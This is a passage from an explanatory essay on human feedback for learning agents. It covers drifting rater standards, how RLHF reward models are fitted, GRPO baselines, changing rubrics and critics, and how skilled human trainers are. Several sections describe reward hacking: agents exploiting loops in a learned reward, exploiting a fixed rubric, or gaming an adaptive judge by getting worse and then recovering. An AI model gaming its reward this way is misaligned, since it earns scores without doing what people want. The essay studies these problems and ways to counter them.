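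The remaining explanations are that people raised their standard or that they examined the same answers more closely, and we can't tell from the votes which it was. The change also took months, and people were probably comparing old models with newer ones, whereas a dog's owner can compare the dog with how it behaved before. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make people harsher in the next, so a single good example may do little to raise anyone's standard.

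The virtual-dog experiment is still the best evidence that a learner's history affects the feedback it receives in training sessions. However, the experiment lasted only three walks and compared different groups of people on the third, so it did not measure how any one person's standard changed.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test whether a person's standards have changed by replaying an early clip late in a session and checking whether the person gives it the same score. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test for AI answers, in which people see stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers. In a training session, the researchers would need to vary whether the learner improves between the two showings.

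Suppose people spend half an hour scoring a simulated dog without knowing that it follows a script. Early on, everyone sees it take the detour, take the shortest path and trample the flowers, once each. For half the participants, the dog then improves until it nearly always takes the shortest path, while for the others it keeps making the same mix of good and bad choices. Near the end, everyone sees the three early clips again, presented as new walks.

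Two additions would help identify the cause. Repeating some clips after a minute or two would measure plain inconsistency, as the repeated kidney questions did. Giving half of each group a rest just before the replays would show how much of the change was due to fatigue.

| Cause | Replayed detour, improved dog | Replayed detour, unimproved dog | Replayed shortest path, improved dog | Effect of a rest |
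|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised criterion | Clearly lower, perhaps negative | Little change | Little change | None |
| Weaning | Less praise | Little change | Less praise | None |
| Fatigue | Weaker or no feedback | Weaker or no feedback | Weaker or no feedback | Feedback recovers |
| Inconsistency | Varies as much as after a minute | Varies as much as after a minute | Varies as much as after a minute | None |

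The main result would be the difference between the two groups' changes. Suppose the average score for the detour fell 30 points with the improved dog, from 20 to −10, and 8 points with the other, from 20 to 12. About 22 of the 30 points would be due to the dog's improvement, and the other 8 to something that affects everyone, such as the passing of time.

Impatience could distort this comparison, as it may have affected the virtual-dog experiment. If people expected the unimproved dog to have learned something by the end, they would raise their criterion for that dog too. Another group could score the same dog after being told it was a recording, like the critics in Knox and colleagues' study. They would have no reason to expect their feedback to change the dog's behavior, and no reason to wean it off rewards.

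Participants might also recognise a replay and repeat their earlier score to seem consistent. Flipping the map left to right would make them less likely to recognise it, without changing how good the walk was.

The experiment would need roughly 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. This assumes that changes in score vary about as much as scores did in the virtual-dog experiment, where the standard deviation was about 22 on a 100-point scale.

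## What happens when a reward model learns from changing standards?

A dog's owner can notice a misunderstanding and correct it on the next walk. Developers who collect 100,000 judgements of a language model's answers have less chance to do so. They fit a reward model to the judgements, and it then scores answers in place of people during training. If people's standards changed while they were judging, the reward model still combines all their judgements into one set of scores.

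### How developers build and use a reward model

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train the language model on example prompts and answers. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

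The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will choose answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 10 and B scores 6, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 98%. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people give ratings instead, developers can fit the model by bringing its predictions close to those ratings. When the same behaviour has several different ratings, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average.

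In the last stage, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model's answers move away from those it gave at the start of that stage. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that this penalty limits how far the model can drift but does not correct an outdated reward.

To train a robot's reward model, people compare short clips of behaviour. The model usually gives each step a reward and adds these up to score the clip. The robot can exploit loops in this learned reward, just as it can in live praise.

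Developers introduce the assumption of a fixed standard when they fit the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains that the usual method treats disagreement between people as noise around one stable preference. The data typically record the prompt, the answers and the person's choice, but not how long the person had been working or what they had seen before. Early judgements therefore count as much as late ones, as they do in Advise.

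### How pooled ratings can favour the second-best route

Suppose an owner rates a dog's walks during three stages of training. A bad route is worth 0, an alright route 6 and a good route 10. Each rating is the value of the route the dog took minus the value of its usual route.

| Stage | Usual route | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One | Bad | Eight bad routes at 0, two alright routes at +6 |
| Two | Alright | Eight alright routes at 0, two good routes at +4 |
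| Three | Good | Ten good routes at 0 |

The alright route averages $(2 \times 6 + 8 \times 0)/10 = 1.2$. The good route averages $(2 \times 4 + 10 \times 0)/12 = 0.67$, and the bad route averages 0. A reward model fitted to all 30 ratings therefore ranks the alright route first, and a dog trained with it will learn to take the detour.

Each rating is correct for the comparison behind it. The 6 meant "better than trampling the flowers" and the 4 meant "better than the detour", but the reward model treats them as points on the same scale. The good route's average also falls once the dog has mastered it, because each further perfect walk is rated zero.

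The example simplifies the advantage by comparing each walk with the dog's most common route. The exact state value also includes the occasional better walks, so it is 1.2 in the first stage and 6.8 in the second. With exact advantages, the good route averages 0.53 and the alright route 0.32. The order is now correct, but the gap is 0.21 instead of 4. If the dog took the good route 19 times in the last stage instead of ten, the alright route would again have the higher average.

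Giving old ratings less weight doesn't help here. If each stage counts half as much as the next, the alright route averages 0.67 and the good route 0.36. A better fix would be to record the dog's usual route at each stage and add that route's value back to each rating. Every detour would then score 6 and every good walk 10. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) makes the related argument that a learner can misread comparisons if it doesn't know which policy produced the behaviour. With a real owner, though, the designer would have to guess what baseline the owner had in mind.

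### Why comparisons are safer

Now suppose the owner sees the alright and good routes side by side, both from the same starting point, and picks the better one. If the owner judges both against a baseline $v$, the difference between them is

$$(6 - v) - (10 - v) = 6 - 10 = -4$$

The baseline cancels out, so the owner prefers the good route by the same margin whether the dog usually takes the bad, alright or good one. Pref-GUIDE used the same cancellation to remove the effect of slow changes in a person's leniency.

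RLHF gets this protection automatically because people compare answers to the same prompt. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general rule that adding any amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A rater who grows equally stricter about all answers to a question will still pick the same one.

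### When comparisons still fail

The baseline cancels only if both clips start in the same situation. Suppose one clip shows a dog taking the detour when it usually tramples the flowers, an improvement of 6. The other starts at the doorstep and shows a dog going inside as it always does, which is worth 10 but is no improvement. An owner who judges improvement will choose the first clip, and the reward model will score the detour higher than going inside.

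This could teach a robot to seek out situations it used to handle badly, because improving in them earned the most approval. A language model in an ordinary question-and-answer setting can't do this because it doesn't choose its prompts.

Comparisons also fail if the owner starts caring about something new. Suppose that in March the owner cares only about the flowers and rates the two clean routes equally. In May the owner also wants speed and chooses the good route 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of both judgements will predict 74%, a gap of about 1 point instead of 4. Giving old judgements less weight does help in this case, because the May comparisons measure the new criterion directly. *Controllable AI* describes research in which such weighting provably limited the loss caused by changing preferences. Standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a language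 model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, got worse.

People may also disagree about what will happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip it takes a single step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps in a different direction. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, so the shorter clip scores higher. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will still choose the longer clip, while someone who thinks the robot will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, will choose the shorter one.

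A learner's progress can change these expectations. If a clip ends with the dog at the edge of the flowerbed, in March the owner expects it to walk through the flowers, but by May the owner expects it to go around them. The owner might then reverse their judgement of the same two clips, even though their goal has not changed and both clips start in the same place.

Marklund and Van Roy solve this by fitting two functions, one for the reward within the clip and one for the reward the person expects afterward. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the person's goal even if the expectation is wrong. In chess, for instance, a person may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because that makes winning more likely. The separate function for expected future reward stops the program from treating the capture as a goal in itself.

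### Preferences based on regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Researchers usually assume that people judge it by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference. The regret is 0 for the first clip but 4 for the second, where the learner wastes two steps and needs two more to get back.

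Regret is an advantage with the sign reversed, measured against the best possible policy instead of the current one. The detour therefore has a regret of 4 whatever the dog's habits. If the owner had rated each walk by its regret, taking off 10, 4 and 0 points for the three routes, the pooled ratings would have ranked the routes correctly.

Knox and colleagues tested their idea with online workers, who first learned how a delivery van on a grid gained and lost money. The fifty who passed checks for understanding and attention made 1,812 choices between short clips. On choices not used to fit the models, the regret model gave the option people chose a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Reward functions based on regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data, though both methods worked with enough data.

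This is modest evidence that people consider more than the rewards in the clip. It doesn't show that they compare behaviour with the ideal rather than with the learner's habits, because participants weren't watching a learner improve. Regret alone also wouldn't predict the praise that the improved virtual dog received, on average, for taking the detour.

Knox and colleagues also showed that partial return can lose information the learner needs. Comparing clips of equal length cancels any constant added to the reward for every step, just as it cancels a changing baseline. If the reward for each step should be −1 but the fitted model gives +1, the comparisons don't reveal the error, and the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

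The difference between the two theories matters less for language models. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most training treats a whole answer as one decision, which removes most of that difference. The difference could matter more once developers train models on comparisons of long conversations or tasks with many steps.

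### Scores relative to the model's own average

Many language models now learn from comparisons with their own current performance, but a program makes the comparison. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times and a judge scores each answer. The program then calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

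In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Training compares each score with the mean, 0.5, and so makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such group-relative methods as the default for training language models by reinforcement learning.

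The group mean estimates how well the model currently does on that prompt, so subtracting it from an answer's score estimates that answer's advantage. COACH depends on the human trainer to make this comparison. GRPO makes it automatically, so the judge only has to rate each answer's quality.

If the judge already scores answers relative to a baseline, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a person scores every answer in a group against the model's usual standard, $v$. This lowers each score and the group's mean by $v$, so subtracting the mean cancels $v$ and the relative scoring does no harm.

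A reward model fitted to pooled relative ratings is more dangerous. In the dog example, it gives the alright route 1.2 and the good route 0.67. If a group contains one of each, GRPO encourages the alright route and discourages the good one, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small error into a full-strength signal of +1 and −1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar effect in a recommendation task. When only one of 40 people had named an item, a single correct guess could get the same advantage as a guess that all 40 had named.

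An answer's score can also depend on the other answers in the group, for instance if the judge reports the share of them that it beats. Gao and colleagues proved that subtracting the group mean then changes what the model learns, because it rewards an answer for lowering the others' scores. When the scores are win rates within a group, their average is the same however good the answers are, so it can't show whether the model is improving. GRPO still strengthens this part of the signal, doubling it when there are two answers. The paper's experiments mainly concern rewards for variety. In one, a model was supposed to reproduce the range of human opinion on survey questions. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the model's squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method lowered it to 0.08.

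Even when the judge scores answers against a fixed standard, GRPO rewards an answer for beating its group's average, whether or not it is correct. *CoRPO* (2025) objects that this can reinforce failed answers. If the average score is −0.8, a wrong answer that scores −0.5 becomes more likely. An animal trainer might do this deliberately, since shaping starts by rewarding better failures. It helps only if the better failures lead towards success, and a wrong answer that earns partial credit may not.

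### Fresh judgements

Developers can also collect new judgements as the model changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of collecting judgements. In offline RLHF, developers collect judgements only of the starting model's answers. In periodic RLHF, they stop at intervals to collect judgements of the current model's answers, then train again using all the data so far. In online RLHF, they update both the reward model and the language model after every small batch of judgements.

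Researchers at Google DeepMind tested these methods on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, collecting choices in batches of 64. Their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

Fresh answers don't explain the whole gain. The method also estimated what the reward model was unsure about and used this to select informative pairs. It also added a small positive amount to every training signal, which prevented the performance collapse that the researchers saw with earlier online methods.

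The judgements came from a simulator, a larger reward model with a fixed standard. The experiment therefore shows that judgements of current answers can be much more useful even when the standard stays the same. It did not test whether they help when people's standards change.

The trouble in the three-stage example came from combining ratings that had different baselines, even though each rating was up to date when the owner gave it. Keeping only the latest ratings wouldn't help, because the third stage contains only good walks and gives no information about the detour. The owner would need to make new comparisons between different routes, so the dog must still sometimes try the others.

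### Rubrics and critics that change

Several groups have built systems whose automatic feedback changes as the learner improves. Many use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to judge another model's work.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training models for writing and role-play. After every five training steps, a program examined recent answers and their scores for signs that the scoring had stopped working. It could then change the criteria, how the judge scored them, or how the system combined the scores. Before adopting a change, the program applied the old and new versions to the same saved answers and kept the old version if the new one was no better.

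*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that improves the software that gives a language model instructions, tools and memory, but leaves the model itself unchanged. RuHarness uses a rubric to decide which weakness to fix next. A criterion becomes dormant when the agent stops making the mistake it covers and can become active again if the mistake returns, much as a dog trainer goes back a step when a behaviour deteriorates.

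*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that searches for information and, when stuck, can ask a critic what to try next. Training alternates between improving the agent and improving the critic, using the agent's latest failures.

The table compares each system with a version in which the feedback did not change. The scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

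| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Changing feedback | Fixed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRS, role-play | The scoring system | The final benchmark | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| RuHarness, unseen tasks | The rubric | The test of task success | 53.7 | 44.4 |
| CAFE, one search benchmark | The critic's advice | The reward for correct answers | 86.6 | 83.6 |

The fixed version of EvoRS used the scoring system that EvoRS had reached by the end of training. This system had helped produce the best model, but it worked much less well when the researchers used it from the start. An animal trainer who demanded a full spin on the first day might have a similar problem. However, the result doesn't show whether the final system was too demanding for an untrained model or checked for the wrong faults. The benefit of changing the system was also much smaller in writing, where the changing system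 scored 57.0 and the fixed one 56.3.

In the RuHarness study, the system scored slightly worse with its original rubric (44.4) than with no rubric (45.8). Chen and colleagues suggest that an outdated rubric keeps directing attention to problems the agent has already overcome.

Liu and colleagues also paired agents with critics from different stages of training. From the third round onwards, each agent did best with the critic from its own round. The final critic was not the best for earlier agents, so the critic's changes were more than a general improvement. But the agent and critic in each round were the same neural network in two roles, which might also help them work well together.

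### Changes in people and changes in a judge

The automatic feedback in these systems changes by design, so their success doesn't show that it helps when human standards change. People can raise their standards without deciding to. A developer can also save every version of an automatic judge and run it on new answers, but can't recover a person's earlier standard to do the same.

An automatic judge can also become less useful without changing. Li and colleagues found that, under a fixed scoring method, later answers received scores in a narrow range. If every answer in a group gets the same score, each score equals the group's mean and GRPO gets no training signal. Stricter criteria can separate the answers again. Raising a standard may be equally useful when a person is the judge, because it lets them keep distinguishing between answers that would all have seemed excellent a month earlier.

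Raters' standards can appear to change when they haven't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often answer rating questions without a settled opinion. In its analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the mix of raters changes between March and May, the average standard could appear to move even though no one changed their mind.

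Keeping the reward model fixed when people's preferences change has its own risks. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which this led to reward hacking, where the learner gets high scores without doing what people want. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that can adapt to new preferences. The model also uses how long people take to choose, and it handled changed preferences better on both artificial data and real human decisions.

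### The case for a fixed standard

With a fixed standard, an auditor can read the criteria, apply them to saved answers and check that the scores haven't changed. A score of 70 also means the same thing in May as it did in March. If the standard is meant to rise with the learner, scores can stay level while the learner improves, or rise because someone has relaxed the criteria.

A fixed standard is also harder for the learner to manipulate. If a judge revises its criteria based on the learner's answers, the learner can exploit it the same way it can exploit a percentile schedule, by getting worse and then recovering. Each of the three systems above also had a fixed test of success or quality, so none relied on such a judge alone.

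Mathematical guarantees are also easier to prove for fixed signals. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the classic proof about potential-based bonuses assumes the potential doesn't change over time.

But a learner may still exploit a standard that it can't change, because a fixed rubric gives it plenty of time to find weaknesses. In the writing experiment by Li and colleagues, the untrained model scored 7.7 on a measure of reward hacking. Training with two kinds of fixed rubric raised the score to 13.8 and 14.7, while training with EvoRS lowered it to 6.5.

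Developers can get some of the benefits of both by changing the training feedback while keeping the final test fixed. RuHarness does this by adopting a change only if the agent then succeeds on more of a separate set of tasks. Similarly, a dog trainer who accepts a quarter turn this week and a half turn next week is working towards the same full spin in both weeks. In both cases the final test has to stay out of the learner's daily rewards, or the learner will have as much opportunity to exploit it as any other fixed rubric.

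## Do skilled trainers give learning agents better feedback?

The case for learning from animal trainers combines evidence about professionals who train animals with evidence about the online workers and students who trained most of the virtual dogs. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right to take working animals as proof of what simple signals can achieve, a professional should get better results from a learning program than a beginner does. A literature search found no study that tested this by asking professional animal trainers to teach a software agent or robot.

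Researchers have sometimes used animal training methods without recruiting professional trainers. Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, modelled their experiment on animal training. A simulated drone had to learn which of three objects to find for each of three commands, using the user's facial expressions as its reward. The 16 users, volunteers with academic backgrounds, taught it all three commands in 57% of sessions.

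### Dog trainers and a virtual dog

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the rat-chasing experiment by Loftin and colleagues, who recruited some volunteers from online dog-training communities. An earlier report on the same work by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, calls these recruits "amateur dog trainers". Participants rated their experience on a four-point scale that ended with "I am an Expert". *Professional Dog Trainers' Perspectives on Training Methods* reports that dog training remains largely unregulated, so even a professional title would not have guaranteed skill.

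The SABL algorithm took longer to learn in the second volunteer study, where all but four participants had trained a dog, than in the first. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the dog trainers' habit of rewarding correct responses and ignoring mistakes. SABL was set to disregard a lack of feedback, so it learned nothing from the mistakes they ignored.

Dog trainers have good reason to avoid punishment, because it can have unwanted side effects on a dog. Punishing a program has no such side effects, and the researchers' simulations suggest that it can save the trainer a lot of work. The table shows how a SABL learner did on the 15-by-15 grid when it knew the trainer's strategy.

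| Simulated trainer | Steps needed | Signals given |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 41 |
| Reward-focused | 65 | 51 |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 11 |

The differences in steps are within the margin of error, but the difference in signals is clear. As the learner improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so a punishment-focused trainer needs to give fewer signals, and the learner correctly takes silence as approval.

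The program may also discard some of a trainer's feedback. One participant gave up to five rewards for a single correct response. SABL counts only the last signal for each action, so it would have treated five rewards as one.

There is also no evidence that experienced dog trainers made fewer mistakes. Loftin and colleagues did not report error rates by dog-training experience. About 8.5% of the volunteers' signals were wrong, compared with 3.4% in the first group of paid online workers, but the workers could earn a bonus for success.

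### How far people fall short of the best teaching

Another way to judge human teachers is to compare them with a computer that has worked out the fastest way to teach a particular learner. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this with a virtual dog on a row of four tiles, with the door to its home at the right-hand end. The dog started on the tile next to the door and was returned to that tile each time it got home. The teacher had to get the dog to prefer moving right on every tile.

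The best teacher first gets the dog to move away from home, by punishing it for going in or rewarding it for moving left. Once the dog reaches the far end, the teacher trains it to go right instead. This method takes 11 steps on average. The obvious approach, praising the dog for going through the door, fails because the dog keeps going through it and hardly ever visits the other three tiles.

The researchers recruited 791 people online and analysed 749 of them. Each person trained three dogs of the same type and had up to 40 steps for each. Of the six types, four maximised reward with different discount factors, and two treated feedback as a signal about which action was correct. An on-screen "brain scanner" showed everyone the dog's current preferences. For half the participants, it also previewed how each possible reward would change those preferences.

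| Type of dog | Success with preview | Success without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, $\gamma = 0$ | 51% | 47% |
| Reward maximiser, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% | 47% |
| Reward maximiser, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 37% | 35% |
| Reward maximiser, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 22% | 25% |
| Signal-reader that adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Signal-reader that averages feedback | 27% | 26% |

The computed teacher always succeeded. When people succeeded, they took between 21 and 25 steps on average. The preview made them slightly faster but had no significant effect on how often they succeeded.

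People again found far-sighted reward maximisers hard to teach. Signal-readers did worse than short-sighted maximisers, which is surprising because signal-readers were the easiest to teach in the experiments by Ho and colleagues. This is probably because signal-readers are slow to replace old feedback. The averaging dog and the maximiser with $\gamma = 0$ both consider only the feedback on the action itself, and differ only in how quickly new feedback replaces old. Suppose a teacher praises a step to the left five times (a value of 1 each time) and then punishes it once (−1). The dog that adds up feedback now values the step at 4, and the averaging dog values it at 0.67. The short-sighted maximiser, which moves 90% of the way to the latest signal, values it at −0.8 and is ready to go right.

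This task requires the teacher to reverse an earlier lesson, which favours learners that forget quickly. If the right answer never changed, forgetting quickly would make a learner vulnerable to every mistaken signal.

Chuang and colleagues also checked whether the order of people's feedback mattered. They shuffled the signals each person had given for the same action, then used the shuffled signals to train simulated dogs. None of the dogs learned the task. If people had always given the same feedback for an action, shuffling would have changed nothing.

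The gap between people and the computed teacher is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers removed 203 dogs that had learned in fewer steps than the optimum, reasoning that their teachers had probably been lucky. But the optimum of 11 steps is an average, which must include the computed teacher's own lucky runs. Restoring the 203 dogs would raise the overall success rate from about 35% to 41%. The proof that all the reward maximisers can be taught equally fast also assumes that the teacher can give rewards of any size, whereas participants could only give rewards between −1 and 1.

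A professional might do better, but the task doesn't allow trainers to rearrange the surroundings, which is one of their best tools. Bailey advises trying this before resorting to shaping. With a real dog, a trainer would carry it to the far end and start there.

### Teaching people to score a robot

*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) tested whether novices can learn to give better rewards. Twenty novices scored the movements of a small robot arm that had to reach a point. For each score, they saw the arm's position and an arrow showing its next movement, then set a slider. The robot learned from only eight scores.

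The ideal score depended on the arm's distance from the target, $d$, and the length of the movement, $u$, both in millimetres:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{d^2 + u^2}{100}$$

This formula doesn't include the direction of movement. If the arm is 30 mm from the target, a 20 mm movement scores −13 whether it goes towards the target or away from it. Staying still scores −9. The robot has to learn on its own that moving closer leads to better scores later.

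Few people would score a robot like this without being told to, so the lessons introduced the rule in stages. Participants learned that:

- equal distances deserve equal scores if the movements are the same length;
- direction makes no difference;
- a greater distance lowers the score;
- a longer movement also lowers it, because large movements could damage the robot.

The participants then practised on random examples. Half of them saw the ideal score next to their own throughout the lessons, and the other half did the same exercises without it.

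| Change in the guided group | Reaching a point (practised) | Reaching a line (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in people's scores | Down 83% | Down 64% |
| Error in the robot's path | Down 89% | Down 70%, not significant ($p = 0.27$) |

The unguided group did not improve significantly on either task. So the lessons clearly taught people to score better, including on the new task, but it isn't certain that the robot benefited there. Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of reaching a line earn the same total reward, which would make the effect of better scoring harder to detect in the robot's path. The new task was also very similar to the old one, using the distance to a line instead of a point.

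The researchers trained another ten people to show the robot the right movements directly. The robot followed these demonstrations more accurately for the first 2.8 seconds of the practised task and 0.7 seconds of the new one. Over longer periods, the robot did better when trained with rewards.

These participants learned how to write rewards for a reward maximiser. The same scores would fail with a TAMER agent, which would stay still in every position because it picks whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. So people can learn to give "better" feedback only for a particular kind of algorithm.

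### Making the learner easier to read

An animal trainer can see when a dog hesitates. A program normally acts at the same speed whether it is certain or guessing, so Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, built a virtual dog that slowed down when it was unsure. It measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs about which action was best:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

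Here $p_a$ is the probability that action $a$ is the right one. The entropy is zero when the dog is certain and rises as its beliefs become more evenly spread. A formula converted entropy into a pause, so the dog took a step about every 0.5 seconds when certain, every 1.8 seconds when undecided between two actions, and every 2 seconds when four seemed equally likely.

Sixty online participants taught virtual dogs to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". A dog that varied its speed learned in less time than one that was always slow, with about the same number of actions. It needed fewer actions than a dog that was always fast and did not take significantly longer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three.

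People responded to a larger share of the dog's slow steps than its fast ones, so it got more feedback where it needed it. But they may not have recognised the slowness as hesitation, since a slow step also gave them more time to press a key. Telling people why the speed changed led them to give more feedback, but the dogs learned no better. Of the participants with a preference, 73% preferred a constant speed, often because they found the dog easier to predict.

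In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied what people believe about a learning program when they can only watch it. After interviewing nine people, they showed 34 online participants videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm early, midway and late in training. Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned closely followed its actual progress. This gives some support to the view that trainers give feedback by comparing what a learner does with its usual behaviour, which requires them to judge what is usual.

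People were less reliable about how the robots learned. One thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants, but its algorithm only stored a value for each action in each position. In the interviews, someone said the agent was looking for the safest route, but its reward had nothing to do with safety. Hilpert and colleagues suggest designing displays to correct such beliefs, for example to keep teachers from creating positive reward cycles. They have not tested this, and the small effect of the "brain scanner" preview is a reason for caution.

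### Adapting the algorithm or training the people

The best argument for adapting algorithms is that one improvement helps every user. I-SABL did much better than SABL with the dog trainers because it could infer what their silence meant, and the trainers didn't have to change how they trained. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends the idea to groups by estimating how reliable each trainer is while the agent learns from all of them. This could make good use of a few experts. By the formula behind Advise, one trainer who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, with odds of 9 to 1 compared with about 7.6 to 1.

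Adaptation can also go wrong if an algorithm judges trainers' reliability by how much they agree, because it may discount the one expert who has raised the criterion while five beginners go on praising the old standard. Designers also need to know whether people's actual feedback fits the algorithms' assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues called for studies of this with more diverse participants.

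Training people can supply information that no algorithm could recover. If someone always rewards too late or never notices a fault, a better method of interpreting their feedback is of limited help. Sun and colleagues' lessons were also quite simple, and a computer could give them to anyone.

Teaching people to train real animals seems to take more effort. Behaviorist Book Club's *Practitioner Development* summarises a study in which volunteers learned to teach dogs to sit and wait. Written instructions were not enough. A video helped, but the volunteers reached the required standard only after someone demonstrated the method and gave them feedback on their performance. Their skill in teaching "sit" did not carry over to "wait". The dogs obeyed more often when the volunteers followed the procedure more closely, so the coaching was useful, but it took up another person's time.

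Training people to give feedback adds proportionally less time when each person gives a lot of it. Suppose 50 raters each judge 2,000 answers for an AI developer, at a minute per answer. Training each rater for an hour would add 50 hours to about 1,670 hours of work, or 3%. But if 100,000 households each spend ten minutes teaching a cleaning robot, an hour's lesson for each household would take six times as long as teaching the robot. A developer with a small, stable group of raters can therefore train them well, while a product for the public has to work with untrained users.

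### How much of a trainer's skill would transfer

Some of an animal trainer's skill consists of managing a body. The trainer has to stop before the animal gets full or tired, and avoid fighting instincts like those that led the Brelands' pigs to root with their coins. None of this helps with a program. Other skills would transfer only in part:

| Skill | With an animal | With a program |
|---|---|---|
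| Precise timing | Shows which act earned the food | Still needed for live feedback, but not for finished texts |
| Small steps | Keep rewards coming and prevent frustration | Help when the full task is too hard to succeed at by luck |
| Avoiding punishment | Prevents unwanted side effects | Can waste information if the algorithm ignores silence |
| Reading the learner | Posture and attention show when to change the task | Works only if the designer makes uncertainty visible |

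Trainers might also have to learn to look for exploits such as positive reward cycles, in which an agent repeats a loop of actions to keep collecting reward. A dog would usually get tired or bored and stop. The risk grows when a reward model replaces the trainer. A robot that makes 30 decisions a second makes 108,000 in an hour, so a flaw that affects one decision in 10,000 will come up about 11 times. If the flaw earns a high reward, the robot can learn to seek it out.

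Professional trainers tend to blame the training plan when an animal makes a mistake, which should help them give learning agents better feedback. They might notice that an agent is stuck in a loop sooner than the online participants who kept rewarding it.

An experiment could settle this by having professionals, pet owners and people with no training experience teach the same set of learners. The choice of learners would matter, because professionals might look worse than beginners with only a version of SABL that ignored silence, but better with only I-SABL. Conversely, Washington State University's announcement of the variable-speed dog, *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks* (2016), reports that the researchers hoped people could eventually use the program to become better animal trainers.
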